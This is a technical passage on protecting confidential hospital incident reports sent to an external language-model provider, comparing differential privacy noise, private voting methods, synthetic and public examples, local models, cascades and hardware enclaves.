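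Nearly one sensitive word in five is still exposed at the recommended setting. Some are exposed because the noise happens to leave them unchanged, as it does with all seven letters of "Thorley" about 10 per cent of the time. Complete names and street addresses were harder to restore than single names and cities. The provider also chooses the model that restores the text, and much stronger models than GPT-4o mini are available, so Batan Arachchige and colleagues advise setting epsilon against a strong model.

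The protection for names depends on the provider not having a list of candidates. At $\varepsilon = 5.5$, about five letters of "Thorley" stay unchanged on average. Each position where a listed name matches the scrambled text multiplies that name's odds by $e^{5.5}$, or about 245, relative to a name that doesn't match there. If "Thorley" matches in five positions and the next-best surname in two, the odds favour "Thorley" by nearly 15 million to one. Batan Arachchige and colleagues treat this as a different kind of attack because it depends on outside data, but it is an ordinary risk for the hospital because a ward's web page may list the staff.

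This method does not protect the merger, because it relies on the provider's model restoring common words, and the sentence about the river and the two boards consists of them. "Lighthouse" is also common enough for the model to restore.

### Sending the same old report many times

The hospital sends 4,000 copies of old reports a month from an archive of 5,000, so the average old report goes out about ten times a year. If the software adds fresh noise each time, the epsilons add up, and ten copies of a report at 360 each come to 3,600. At $\varepsilon = 1$, 1-Diffractor would leave a word in place in nearly half of the copies, so the provider could estimate the original text by lining up the copies and taking the most common word in each position.

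Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, measured this effect for numbers. They invented small firms that repeatedly ask a language model about the same prices and costs, and had an attacker try to estimate each firm's profit margin to within five percentage points. When a method called Preempt added noise to each amount at $\varepsilon = 2$, the attacker succeeded for 18.9 per cent of firms after one prompt and 51.1 per cent after 16. Another method uses a secret rule to replace the numbers with different ones in the same order. With a new rule for each prompt, success rose from 25.0 to 59.4 per cent.

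Reusing the secret rule stopped nearly all of this growth. For an attacker that looked at all the products in a prompt together, 16 prompts raised the success rate by 30.0 percentage points with a new rule each time and by 0.6 points with the same rule. Using a new rule each time is less safe because each one gives the provider another independent view of the same numbers.

The hospital should therefore add noise to each old report once, before indexing, and send that stored version every time. The provider can then recognise repeated copies, but it learns nothing new about the original words from them. This doesn't help when Agnes Thorley appears in 12 separate reports, because each report has its own noise.

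### Reconstructing the noisy text

Word-level mechanisms process each word in isolation, so the unchanged words give clues to those that changed. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested whether a language model could use these clues to undo the noise. They applied four mechanisms (SanText+, vector noise, the Mahalanobis version of vector noise, and 1-Diffractor) to Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, posts from a mental-health forum, and Enron emails. Every text in a collection had the same total budget, which the software divided equally among its words.

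The attacker knew the mechanism and its privacy budget. It ran three similar texts through the mechanism, showed a language model the noisy and original versions of each, and asked the model to restore the target text in the same way. Meisenbacher and colleagues then embedded the restored texts to measure how close they were to the originals, and trained classifiers to identify who wrote the originals.

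Reconstruction nearly always brought the meaning of the text closer to the original. For vector noise on the Yelp reviews at a per-word epsilon of 10, reconstruction with GPT-4o mini raised similarity from 0.45 to 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match. The effect on author identification was mixed. The table shows the percentage of texts whose author a classifier identified before and after GPT-4o mini reconstructed them. The Yelp classifier had trained on texts that had gone through the same process, while the Enron classifier had trained only on originals.

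| Mechanism and epsilon per word | Yelp, noisy | Yelp, reconstructed | Enron, noisy | Enron, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.0 | – | 38.0 | – |
| Vector noise, 1 | 73.5 | 25.6 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Vector noise, 10 | 76.0 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 23.1 |
| Vector noise, 20 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 14.7 | 29.5 |
| 1-Diffractor, 0.1 | 88.4 | 80.8 | 8.7 | 29.2 |
| 1-Diffractor, 1 | 92.3 | 88.3 | 13.0 | 32.3 |
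| 1-Diffractor, 2 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 13.8 | 32.7 |

On Enron, reconstruction removed much of the protection. A classifier trained on ordinary emails had trouble with noisy ones, and the language model made them more like ordinary emails again. On Yelp, reconstruction made authors harder to identify, especially after strong noise. The noisy reviews still had traces of each author's habits, and the language model probably replaced some of these with its own wording. It also changed the number of words, which the noise alone never does.

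Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that the owner run the reconstruction before releasing the text. Because the reconstruction is post-processing, it can't weaken the formal guarantee. The hospital would have to run it with a local model and send only the result. If the hospital sent the noisy version, the provider could study that version directly and ignore any reconstruction that didn't help.

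For incident reports, the loss of accuracy is a serious objection. On the mental-health posts, a classifier with four categories scored 71.8 per cent on the originals, 69.5 per cent after 1-Diffractor at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 56.3 per cent after GPT-4o mini had reconstructed those texts. The exact figures are uncertain because the collection has only 709 posts. An example from the Enron texts shows how errors arise. An employee wrote about having class all day on a Saturday. SanText+ changed some of the words, including "all" to "headache", and in the model's fluent version someone called Hannibal was suffering from "a terrible headache". A similar change to an incident report could introduce a false symptom or injury, and the fluent wording would give the classifier no sign of the error.

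The study doesn't count how many names or numbers the models recovered, so it can't show how often the provider would learn that the patient was Agnes Thorley. The texts were also public, and some of them may have been in the models' training data.

### Adding noise only to detected entities

LPRAG, which He, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mitigating privacy risks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via locally private entity perturbation*, uses its privacy budget on private entities rather than harmless words. According to *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025), it first detects these entities, such as names, ages and medical terms, and divides the budget among them. It then replaces each one at random, with separate mechanisms for words, numbers and phrases. It leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and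 the language model answers from the altered version.

This makes the total much smaller. Zhu and colleagues used an overall budget of 5 when they compared LPRAG with their own method. If that budget covered the hospital's new report and the software divided it equally among the five ordinary identifiers, each would get an epsilon of 1. The combined factor would be $e^{5}$, or about 148, instead of $e^{360}$.

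But the two numbers belong to different guarantees. LPRAG's guarantee applies only to reports that differ solely in the entities it detects. If the detector misses the telephone number, the provider receives the real one, and the epsilon of 5 doesn't account for it. LPRAG would also send the lighthouse and the merger word for word unless its detector had categories for them. This is the same weakness that redaction has, so the hospital would have to measure the detector's miss rate in the same way.

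When the software detects a name, noise has little advantage over a placeholder. [NAME] reveals nothing about which name it replaced, whereas a random replacement at $\varepsilon = 1$ still gives a slight hint. A noisy value is worth sending only if an approximate value helps with the label, as the length of a wait might. Suppose the software accepts waits of up to 12 hours and adds Laplace noise, the standard kind for numbers. The average error is the range divided by epsilon, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 12 hours, and a six-hour wait could easily look like no wait. Even if the hospital used its whole budget of 5 on that number, the average error would be 2.4 hours.

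## Differentially private voting and synthetic examples

Noise does less damage to a count than to a text. Shifting each total in an election by one or two votes usually leaves the winner the same, but changing a few words of an incident report can turn a fall into an overdose. Several methods therefore leave the prompts as they are and add noise to a vote among the model's answers. The noisy vote protects the retrieved reports from people who see the labels, but not from the provider, whose model still reads the reports in the prompts.

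A model's answers can reveal which records are in its prompt because it tends to be more confident about a text it has just seen with its label. Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, put one labelled example in GPT-3's prompt and had it classify that example and 50 other texts. The model usually gave the correct label a higher probability for the text in its prompt. On one collection, an attacker who compared these probabilities would rank a text from the prompt above one from outside it 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Releasing only the label makes this attack harder, and a noisy vote limits what someone can learn by collecting many labels.

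### A vote among ten prompts

Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, call their method DP-ICL. ICL stands for in-context learning, the technical name for learning from examples in the prompt. The hospital's software would take 40 old reports and split them into ten groups of four. It would send ten prompts, each containing one group and the new report, and count the ten labels that came back. It would then add a random number to each category's count and release only the winner:

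$$\operatorname{argmax}_j \left\{ c_j + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) \right\}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of votes for category $j$. The second term is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise scale.

The groups must not overlap. Each old report then affects only one prompt, so replacing it can move at most one vote. One count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, which is a distance of $\sqrt{2}$. To hide a change of that size, it is enough to set

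$$\sigma = \frac{2\sqrt{\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of voters doesn't appear in this formula, so the same noise matters less when more prompts vote.

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the formula gives a noise scale of 13.7. More exact accounting by Koskela and colleagues brings it down to about 10, which is still as large as the total number of votes. Suppose seven prompts answer "falls", two answer "medication" and one answers "equipment". The probability that "falls" stays ahead of "medication" is

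$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{7-2}{10\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Falls" also has to beat the other four categories. The table shows its chances at three budgets, using the more exact accounting.

| Epsilon | Noise scale | "Falls" beats "medication" | "Falls" beats all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 64% | 33% |
| 1 | 5.3 | 75% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 96% | 94% |

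With 50 groups and the same split of votes, an epsilon of 0.5 would work as well as an epsilon of 3 does with 10 groups. But the software would need 200 old reports and 50 prompts to produce one label.

### Results with randomly chosen examples

Wu, Panda and colleagues tested DP-ICL with GPT-3 Babbage, a very small model by current standards. They had 8,000 labelled records and set each budget to cover 10,000 queries. AGNews contains news articles on four topics, and TREC contains questions of six types. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

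| Task | No examples | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | Vote without noise | One prompt with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 52.6 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 68.8 |
| TREC | 23.0 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.0 |

On AGNews, the private vote at $\varepsilon = 1$ was more accurate than an ordinary prompt with no protection, because voting smooths out the effect of a bad set of examples. Voting raised accuracy by 13 points before any noise was added, but it takes ten calls to the model instead of one. Little can be learned about privacy from the TREC results, because the examples hardly helped this model even without noise.

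A privacy budget of 1 could cover 10,000 queries because the software chose the examples at random. Each query used about 40 of the 8,000 records, so any one record had a 0.5 per cent chance of being used. An attacker who saw a label couldn't tell whether a particular record had been used, and this uncertainty reduces the noise needed.

But random selection gives up the benefit of retrieval, which comes from choosing examples similar to the new text.

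### Nearest neighbours and a budget for each record

Koskela and colleagues restore retrieval with software that fetches the 40 records closest to the new text, splits them into ten groups and holds the same noisy vote. Because the new text determines which records take part, the software can't rely on random selection to reduce the noise. Instead, it keeps a separate privacy budget for every record. A query draws only on the budgets of the records it uses, and a record whose budget has run out is excluded from later searches.

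This accounting is valid only if replacing one stored record changes at most one search result. An exact search that compares the query with every record meets that condition. Approximate indexes are faster but may not meet it, so a hospital with a large archive couldn't switch to one without first checking.

Retrieved examples gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and privacy than random ones on AGNews and TREC. The tests used the small open model OPT-1.3B and 200 texts from each dataset. On TREC, accuracy fell as epsilon approached 0.5, where the noise was as large as the number of votes.

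In these classification tests, each record could be used only once. An archive of 8,000 records then lasts

$$8{,}000 / 40 = 200$$

queries. The hospital's 5,000 reports would last for 125, or about a week at 500 new reports a month. The examples would also get worse during that week, as each search used up the closest remaining reports.

The hospital could let each report take part in more queries, but the noise needed for a fixed total privacy budget grows with the square root of the number of uses. The archive would have to answer 12,000 queries to last two years, so the average report would take part 96 times, which requires about ten times as much noise. At a total epsilon of 3, the noise scale would rise from 2 to about 20, and the result of a vote among ten prompts would be close to random.

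Koskela and colleagues also included a simpler comparison, in which the software counts the labels of the retrieved records and adds noise to that count. This is a private form of the neighbour vote and uses no language model. It has 40 votes instead of ten, while one record can still change only one vote. If the labels split in the same proportions as before, with 28 for "falls" and 8 for "medication", "falls" would beat "medication" 92 per cent of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, instead of 64 per cent. The hospital should try this method first because it sends nothing to a provider if the search runs locally.

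More recent work has reduced the accuracy lost to noise in other ways. In *Private PoEtry*, Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026) treat private in-context learning as a product of experts, which combines several models' predictions by multiplying their probabilities. On five datasets covering text classification, mathematics and images with text, they report accuracy more than 30 percentage points higher on average than that of earlier private methods. Like DP-ICL, the method protects the examples from leaking through the model's outputs.

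### Voting on every word of an answer

Generating a sentence by voting requires a vote on every token, rather than the single vote needed for a label. In DPVoteRAG, by Koga and colleagues, between 30 and 50 copies of the model each read the question and one retrieved document. Each copy proposes the next token, a noisy vote picks the winner, and all the copies continue from there. Every vote uses some of the privacy budget, so at an epsilon of 2 per token and a total of 10, the budget runs out after five tokens under simple addition. In an example from Koga and colleagues, the question was what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, and the budget ran out after "The Great Gatsby is a".

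*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of token-level methods in general, and notes that they become impractical for images because a single image can take up hundreds of tokens.

DPSparseVoteRAG uses less of the privacy budget by checking whether the documents are needed. Before each vote, the software finds the token that the model would write without the documents. If a noisy count shows that roughly half or more of the voters agree with that token, the software uses it. The budget falls only when too few agree and the software has to hold a private vote. In the Gatsby example, the model can copy the title from the question, which leaves more of the budget for the word "novel".

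On 100 trivia questions with OPT-1.3B and a total epsilon of 10, the output contained the correct answer 49 per cent of the time with DPVoteRAG and 57 per cent with DPSparseVoteRAG. At an epsilon of 40, these figures rose only slightly, to 51 and 61 per cent. Across several models and two sets of questions, DPSparseVoteRAG mostly beat the same model without retrieval once epsilon reached about 10.

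Koga and colleagues tested under favourable conditions, leaving out questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents and reporting the best settings for each privacy budget. Private voting can't pass on a fact that only one or two records contain, because the guarantee is meant to hide the influence of any single record. If the hospital has two old reports about a rare pump failure, the prompts containing them will be outvoted by the prompts containing the other 38 reports.

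A hospital that sorts reports into categories could use the check from DPSparseVoteRAG. Many reports of falls are easy to classify from the category definitions alone, and for those the software could release the label the model gives without examples. The software would then use the archive's privacy budget mainly for the difficult reports.

Because an epsilon of 10 gives only a weak guarantee, Koga and colleagues also tested an attack on an archive of conversations between patients and doctors. The attacker sent the patient's question from a record and measured how closely the system's reply matched the doctor's real one. Without noise, the attack distinguished stored records from others much better than chance. With DPSparseVoteRAG at $\varepsilon = 10$, it did no better than chance. The real leakage may therefore be far below the theoretical bound, but only the bound covers untested attacks.

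### Answering many questions

The guarantee for DPSparseVoteRAG covers one question. If the hospital asked 100 questions at an epsilon of 10 each, the total epsilon could reach 1,000. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Private-RAG* that repeating the method for every question required a total epsilon above 1,000 to give useful answers.

Like Koskela's, their solution gives each document its own privacy budget. Their first algorithm, MURAG, considers only documents whose similarity to the question exceeds a fixed threshold, and only those documents use up any budget. But a threshold that suits one question may let in far too many documents for another, and all of them use up budget, even those the model never reads. MURAG-ADA sets a new threshold for each question. It sorts the documents into bands of similarity and works down from the most similar, adding up noisy counts of the documents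 in each band until the total is high enough. The counting uses budget only from documents in the bands it reaches.

Both algorithms could answer 100 separate questions at a total epsilon of 10, and in most cases they performed better than the same model without retrieval. In a stronger membership attack, which uses 30 tailored questions about each document, the probability of ranking a stored document above one that was not stored fell from about 0.6 to about 0.5.

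The two algorithms differed most on chains of related questions, which draw on the same documents. With MURAG's fixed threshold, only 17.6 per cent of the retrieved documents were among the 50 most relevant, because earlier questions had used up the others. With adaptive thresholds, the figure was 40.7 per cent. MURAG gave better answers on unrelated questions, since choosing an adaptive threshold uses some of the privacy budget.

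The hospital's reports are more like the related questions, because one fall beside a bed resembles another. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also searched about 20 million Wikipedia documents in most of their tests, so 100 questions used only a tiny fraction of the collection. At 50 documents per search, the hospital's archive would run out after 100 new reports if each old report could be used only once. Allowing five uses would make the archive last longer but multiply the total epsilon by five.

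One suggestion is to reuse earlier answers as extra documents, which uses no more of the privacy budget because those answers already satisfy the differential privacy guarantee. This works less well for a classifier, because an earlier label is only useful as an example alongside the report it belongs to, and that report is confidential.

### Releasing keywords

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes DP-KSA, a method that avoids voting on every token. The software retrieves 80 documents, puts each in its own prompt and collects the answers. It counts how many answers contain each word, then releases the most common words as keywords. The model writes its final answer from a prompt that contains only the question and these keywords.

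Releasing the exact keywords can be safe without adding noise to each count. Replacing one document changes one answer, so it changes any word's count by at most 1. The gap between the counts of the last word on the list and the first word left off can therefore change by at most 2. If that gap is greater than 2, replacing any one document would leave the same words on the list. The software checks the gap with a noisy test. If the test fails, it releases no keywords and the model answers from the question alone.

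The benefit of retrieval was small at strict privacy budgets. With Llama 3.2 3B on questions that people had typed into Google, the F1 score was 21.7 without retrieval, 22.6 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 25.2 at $\varepsilon = 8$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, scores were about the same as without retrieval or lower, because the test failed more often.

### What the provider sees during a private vote

All these methods assume an attacker who can only ask questions and read the answers. In the hospital's case, the provider also receives the prompts, and a short proof shows that no differential privacy guarantee can cover those prompts.

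Let $D$ be an archive that contains a certain fall report, and let $D'$ be the same archive without it. Choose a new report so similar that the search is certain to fetch the fall report from $D$. Now let $S$ be all the possible sets of prompts in which the text of the fall report appears word for word. If the archive is $D$, the provider's prompts are in $S$ with probability 1. If the archive is $D'$, the probability is 0, unless the same text also exists elsewhere. Differential privacy would require

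$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0 + \delta$$

A finite epsilon can satisfy this only if delta is 1, but a guarantee with a delta of 1 doesn't limit what can leak.

Choosing examples at random only delays the problem. In the DP-ICL experiments, a given record had a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in the prompts for one query, so delta would have to be at least 0.005. That is $40/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, and is far too large for a delta. Over 10,000 queries, the chance that a given record never appeared would be $0.995^{10{,}000}$, which is practically zero.

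Private voting also sends the provider more text than ordinary retrieval does. The table shows what the provider would receive for one single-word label if it ran all the voters.

| Method | Old reports sent | Prompts containing them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 8 | 1 |
| DP-ICL | 40 | 10 |
| DPVoteRAG or DPSparseVoteRAG | 30–50 | 30–50 |
| DP-KSA | 80 | 80 |

With DP-ICL, the provider would receive 4,800 words of old reports for each new one, instead of 960. If each old report could be used in only one query, to limit what the labels reveal, the hospital would have sent the provider its entire archive after 125 queries, or about a week.

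Redacting the prompts would help less than it would with eight examples. If each report has five identifiers, forty old reports and one new one contain 205. With 98 per cent recall and independent errors, the chance of missing at least one is $1 - 0.98^{205}$, or about 98 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the eight-example prompt.

The provider also sees the ten votes before the hospital adds any noise. The noise can protect the old reports from the provider only if the hospital runs the voters on its own hardware and adds the noise before sending anything out. DP-KSA is convenient to split between local and external models, because a local model could write the 80 answers and the provider's model could receive only the final prompt, in which the keywords are already differentially private.

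### Synthetic examples

Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*, replace the old records with a few synthetic ones before any query arrives. To write a synthetic fall report, the software draws a random sample of real fall reports and splits them into groups. It puts each group into a prompt that asks a model for another fall report. The software then averages the next-token probabilities from all the prompts, adds noise and keeps the token with the highest result. It draws a new sample of real reports for each subsequent token and repeats the process until the synthetic report is finished.

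Adding noise to tens of thousands of possible tokens would often produce nonsense. The software can therefore limit the choice to the 100 tokens that the model rates most likely from the instruction alone. This restriction doesn't weaken privacy because it doesn't depend on the reports in the archive.

Because of the post-processing property, the hospital can send the finished examples to a provider and use them in any number of prompts without using more of the privacy budget. Tang and colleagues note that the model that writes the examples must be trusted, since it reads the real records. They suggest using an open-source model for that step and the untrusted model only for classification. Their experiments used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which was harmless because the datasets were public, but a hospital that copied this set-up would send its real reports to OpenAI.

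The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of GPT-3 Babbage with four examples in the prompt. DBPedia consists of encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes. The baselines differ from those in the DP-ICL experiments, partly because Tang and colleagues corrected for the model's bias towards certain labels.

| Task | No examples | Examples invented without private data | Synthetic, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Synthetic, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Best result without privacy |
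|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 47.9 | 68.0 | 64.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| TREC | 35.4 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| DBPedia | 30.4 | 60.4 | 81.2 | 83.4 | 82.3 |

The synthetic examples performed almost as well as unprotected ones. But on AGNews, examples that the model invented from an instruction alone did better than those based on private data at $\varepsilon = 1$. Invented examples also did better on DBPedia with Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, scoring 90.4 per cent against 87.2 for synthetic ones at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 88.9 for real ones. A strong model can already write a realistic news article about sport. It can probably also write a realistic report of a fall, but it has no information about whether this hospital files a wrong wristband under mistaken identity or medication. The hospital should therefore test invented examples first, because they use no private data, and use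 synthetic ones only if they improve the labels.

Tang and colleagues set delta to one divided by the number of records, which is loose because a program that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy a delta of that size. They report that the AGNews examples with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.0003 also satisfy an epsilon of 1.9 with a delta of 0.00003, so the stricter delta is practical.

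A fixed set of synthetic examples also loses the advantage of retrieval, and adding more examples may not make up for it. On DBPedia, accuracy rose from 81.8 to 85.7 per cent when the number of real examples increased from four to twelve, but fell from 83.1 to 80.7 per cent with the same increase in synthetic examples at $\varepsilon = 4$. The hospital could generate a larger collection and search it for each new report, but every additional synthetic example of a fall would use more of the fall reports' privacy budget.

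The synthetic reports could also reveal the merger, because the guarantee gives little protection to a secret that 40 reports share. The generator could learn that reports from this hospital often mention a move, and mention one in a synthetic report. There are few enough synthetic reports for someone who knows about the merger to read them before they go out.

### Public texts with private labels

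Duan and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the text from a public source. In their method, PromptPATE, the archive supplies only the labels. They made 200 prompts with one private example each and used each prompt to label the same set of up to 500 public texts. A noisy vote among the prompts decided each label, and texts on which the prompts disagreed too much were discarded. They then tried the labelled texts as examples and kept the one that best predicted the labels of the others. The final prompt contained only that public text and its label.

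The table gives accuracy in per cent with GPT-3 Babbage. The total epsilon was below 0.3, with a delta of 0.000001.

| Task | No examples | Public texts of the same kind | Public texts of another kind | Best private example, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 62.0 | 71.7 | 67.9 | 78.2 |
| TREC | 40.7 | 52.8 | 50.9 | 58.7 |
| DBPedia | 44.2 | 80.3 | 74.6 | 85.6 |

The privacy budget could be so small because the 200 voters mostly agreed. When nearly all of them choose the same label, replacing one private example almost never changes the winner, so each vote reveals very little. Accuracy also stopped improving after about 100 public texts, so few votes were needed.

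The chosen text would contain nothing about the hospital's merger, because its author wrote it elsewhere. The archive influences only the labels and the choice of text. The vote would need only 200 of the 5,000 old reports. As with synthetic examples, the hospital would have to run the voters locally. Duan and colleagues ran theirs on commercial services, including GPT-3 and Claude, so those services received the private examples.

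Tang and colleagues object that suitable public texts may not exist in fields such as health care. The DBPedia result weakens this objection, since news articles worked fairly well as examples for classifying encyclopaedia entries. Some incident narratives are also public, including the 19 from radiation oncology that Wang and colleagues used to test commercial models. A hospital with unusual categories might still find no public text for some of them.

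### The new report

None of these methods hides the new report from the provider. Differential privacy here compares two archives that differ in one old report, and the new report is the same in both. The software sends the full new report ten times with DP-ICL on a provider's model, and once with synthetic or public examples. Protecting the new report with differential privacy would require adding noise to its text, which damages the meaning that the classifier needs.

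The gap widens as the system runs. At 500 new reports a month, the provider would receive 5,000 in ten months, as many as the archive held at the start. If the hospital later adds those reports to the archive and uses them to make synthetic examples, the noise would hide them from people who see the labels, but the provider would already have the originals.

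## Keeping readable text away from the provider

A provider can normally read any text that its model processes. The hospital can avoid this by classifying reports on its own computers, or by renting a model that runs on hardware designed to prevent its operator from reading the data. Encryption can hide an archive from the company that searches it, but the model must still receive the search results as readable text. Contracts and privacy law restrict what a provider may do with text after receiving it.

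| Design | What the provider can read | Whom the hospital still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | Nothing | Its own staff and computers |
| Local model that sends out hard cases | The hard reports and their retrieved examples | The provider, for those reports |
| Hosted model on protected hardware | Nothing, unless the protection fails | The chip makers, the software's authors and anyone with access to the machine |
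| Encrypted search, then an ordinary hosted model | The new report and the retrieved examples | The model's provider |
| Ordinary hosted model with zero retention | The whole prompt | The provider, to delete it |

### A local model on White House documents

Governments face a similar problem when they decide which records to publish. Freedom of information laws let them withhold sensitive passages, but sending unreviewed documents to an outside model to find them may be illegal or politically unacceptable. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) compared a local model with a hosted one on this task.

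The data were 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. Expert reviewers had marked 29 per cent of them as deliberative, meaning they contained advice or opinions given before a decision. American agencies may withhold such material. The local model, Qwen3.5-9B, ran on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The hosted model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google sells for cheap, high-volume work.

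Larooij and Graus tried eight prompt designs with each model. They cared more about recall than precision, because releasing a secret does more harm than withholding a harmless sentence. Their F2 score reflects this. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The table shows six of the designs. "Hard examples" are sentences that the model had misclassified when it saw only the question.

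| Prompt | Qwen recall | Qwen F2 | Gemini recall | Gemini F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.458 | 0.493 | 0.808 | 0.740 |
| Five random examples | 0.603 | 0.599 | 0.654 | 0.638 |
| Five hard examples | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.640 |
| Reasoning steps | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| Reasoning steps and hard examples | 0.800 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Majority vote of two or three agents | 0.400 | 0.442 | 0.787 | 0.729 |

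With its best prompt, Qwen almost matched Gemini, missing about 258 of the 1,291 deliberative sentences compared with about 248 for Gemini. But Gemini needed only the question, while Qwen also needed examples of its own mistakes and instructions to check whether the decision was still open and whether the sentence expressed an opinion. An organisation that switches to a local model should therefore expect to spend time on the prompt, and it needs labelled data to test the changes.

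The local model, Qwen, fell further behind Gemini on the hardest batch of documents. With reasoning steps and hard examples, Qwen found 75.4 per cent of the deliberative sentences and Gemini found 82.7 per cent. Qwen's precision over the whole collection was only 0.542, so nearly half of the sentences it flagged were harmless.

BERT, a much smaller and older model that other researchers had trained on labelled sentences, had a lower recall of 0.710 but a precision of 0.730. Its test may have been easier because sentences from the same document could appear in both the training and test data. Even so, because the hospital has thousands of labelled reports, it should try training a small classifier as well as prompting a local language model.

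Gemini 2.5 Flash was never Google's strongest model, so these results don't show how much accuracy the hospital would lose by avoiding a frontier model. On the other hand, none of the prompts included examples similar to the sentence being classified. Retrieved examples narrowed the gap between a small and a large model in tests by Mishra and colleagues, and they might help Qwen too.

### Turning a model's judgements into rules

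A cascade handles easy cases with a method that needs little computing power and passes only the difficult ones to a stronger model. In a 2026 engineering post, Meta describes a cascade that classifies the company's stored data. For example, it must decide whether a field called "age" gives a person's age or the number of seconds a temporary file should last. Fixed rules settle about 85 per cent of cases within milliseconds. A language model handles the other 15 per cent and uses about 400 times as much computing power per case, so it accounts for nearly 99 per cent of the computing power used.

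Meta creates many of the rules by finding stable patterns in earlier decisions. A rule with one condition becomes a candidate if at least two items fit it and at least 80 per cent of those have the same label. A rule that combines conditions needs ten examples and 95 per cent agreement, and it must also hold on random halves of the data. Meta then tests each candidate on labels that people have reviewed. If the rule passes, it runs alongside the live system for a while without affecting decisions. A person must approve any rule that could weaken the protection of sensitive data.

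The reviewed labels matter because a model can't reliably check itself. In one case, Meta's classifier seemed to improve when engineers scored it against the same model's earlier labels, but scoring it against human labels showed that it had drifted away from the policy.

The hospital could use the same method with a local model. One rule might assign "falls" to any report that contains "fell" and "bed" but no drug name. Incident reports are less regular than database fields, so rules would probably classify fewer than 85 per cent of them. The neighbour vote could classify more if the software accepted its label whenever all eight neighbours had the same label.

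### Why the hard cases may be the sensitive ones

Suppose the hospital's local methods classify 85 per cent of the 500 new reports each month, and the hospital sends the other 75 to a provider. With eight examples for each, the provider would receive 675 reports a month, instead of the 4,500 it would receive if the hospital sent all 500 new reports.

The reduction in risk may be much smaller, because reports are often hard to classify for the same reasons that make them sensitive. A rare device or an unusual sequence of events has few close neighbours in the archive and also helps identify the patient. A report that mixes a medication error with an accusation against a colleague fits two categories and could end up in court. Meta notes that the categories most important for privacy can be rare, which makes them easy for a classifier to miss.

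If 25 of the 500 reports were especially sensitive and 15 of those were among the 75 hard ones, the provider would receive 15 per cent of the reports but 60 per cent of the sensitive ones. The search could add to the problem by fetching other rare incidents as examples.

The software should therefore test for sensitivity separately from difficulty, and withhold from the provider any report that fails either test unless a person has approved it. Meta sends a case to a human reviewer if the model's confidence is low, if three judging prompts disagree, or if the label changes when the software hides one weak piece of evidence. It also sends rare sensitive categories to reviewers when the model is fairly confident. But a sensitivity test can also miss reports. With the 80 per cent recall that Qwen had on the White House sentences, three of the 15 hard and sensitive reports would still go to the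 provider.

At this volume, the hospital may not need the provider. If a safety officer takes five minutes to label each hard report, the month's 75 would take about six hours.

### How protected hardware works

Some organisations can't run a good enough model themselves. A provider can offer them a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on the network and on disk, but the prompt sits in memory as readable text while a model processes it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). The host's operating system and anyone with physical access are among those who could normally read it there (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

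With an enclave, a classification would go through these steps:

1. The provider starts a virtual machine in protected mode. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host's software never holds.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software that the machine loaded and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation, and its signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer.
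3. The graphics processor produces its own attestation and sets up an encrypted link to the protected machine.
4. The hospital's software checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it expects.
5. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can decrypt it. The machine runs the model and returns an encrypted label.

*confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), a post from the small company sol pbc, describes how the company's journal app carries out these checks. Before sending any content, the app verifies signatures from AMD and NVIDIA and rejects processors with outdated firmware. The expected fingerprints are part of the app's open-source code, so the company can't change them without publishing a new release. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

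An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. A program that copied every prompt to a log could still have a valid attestation, so someone has to read the code. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the software behind its service so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data.

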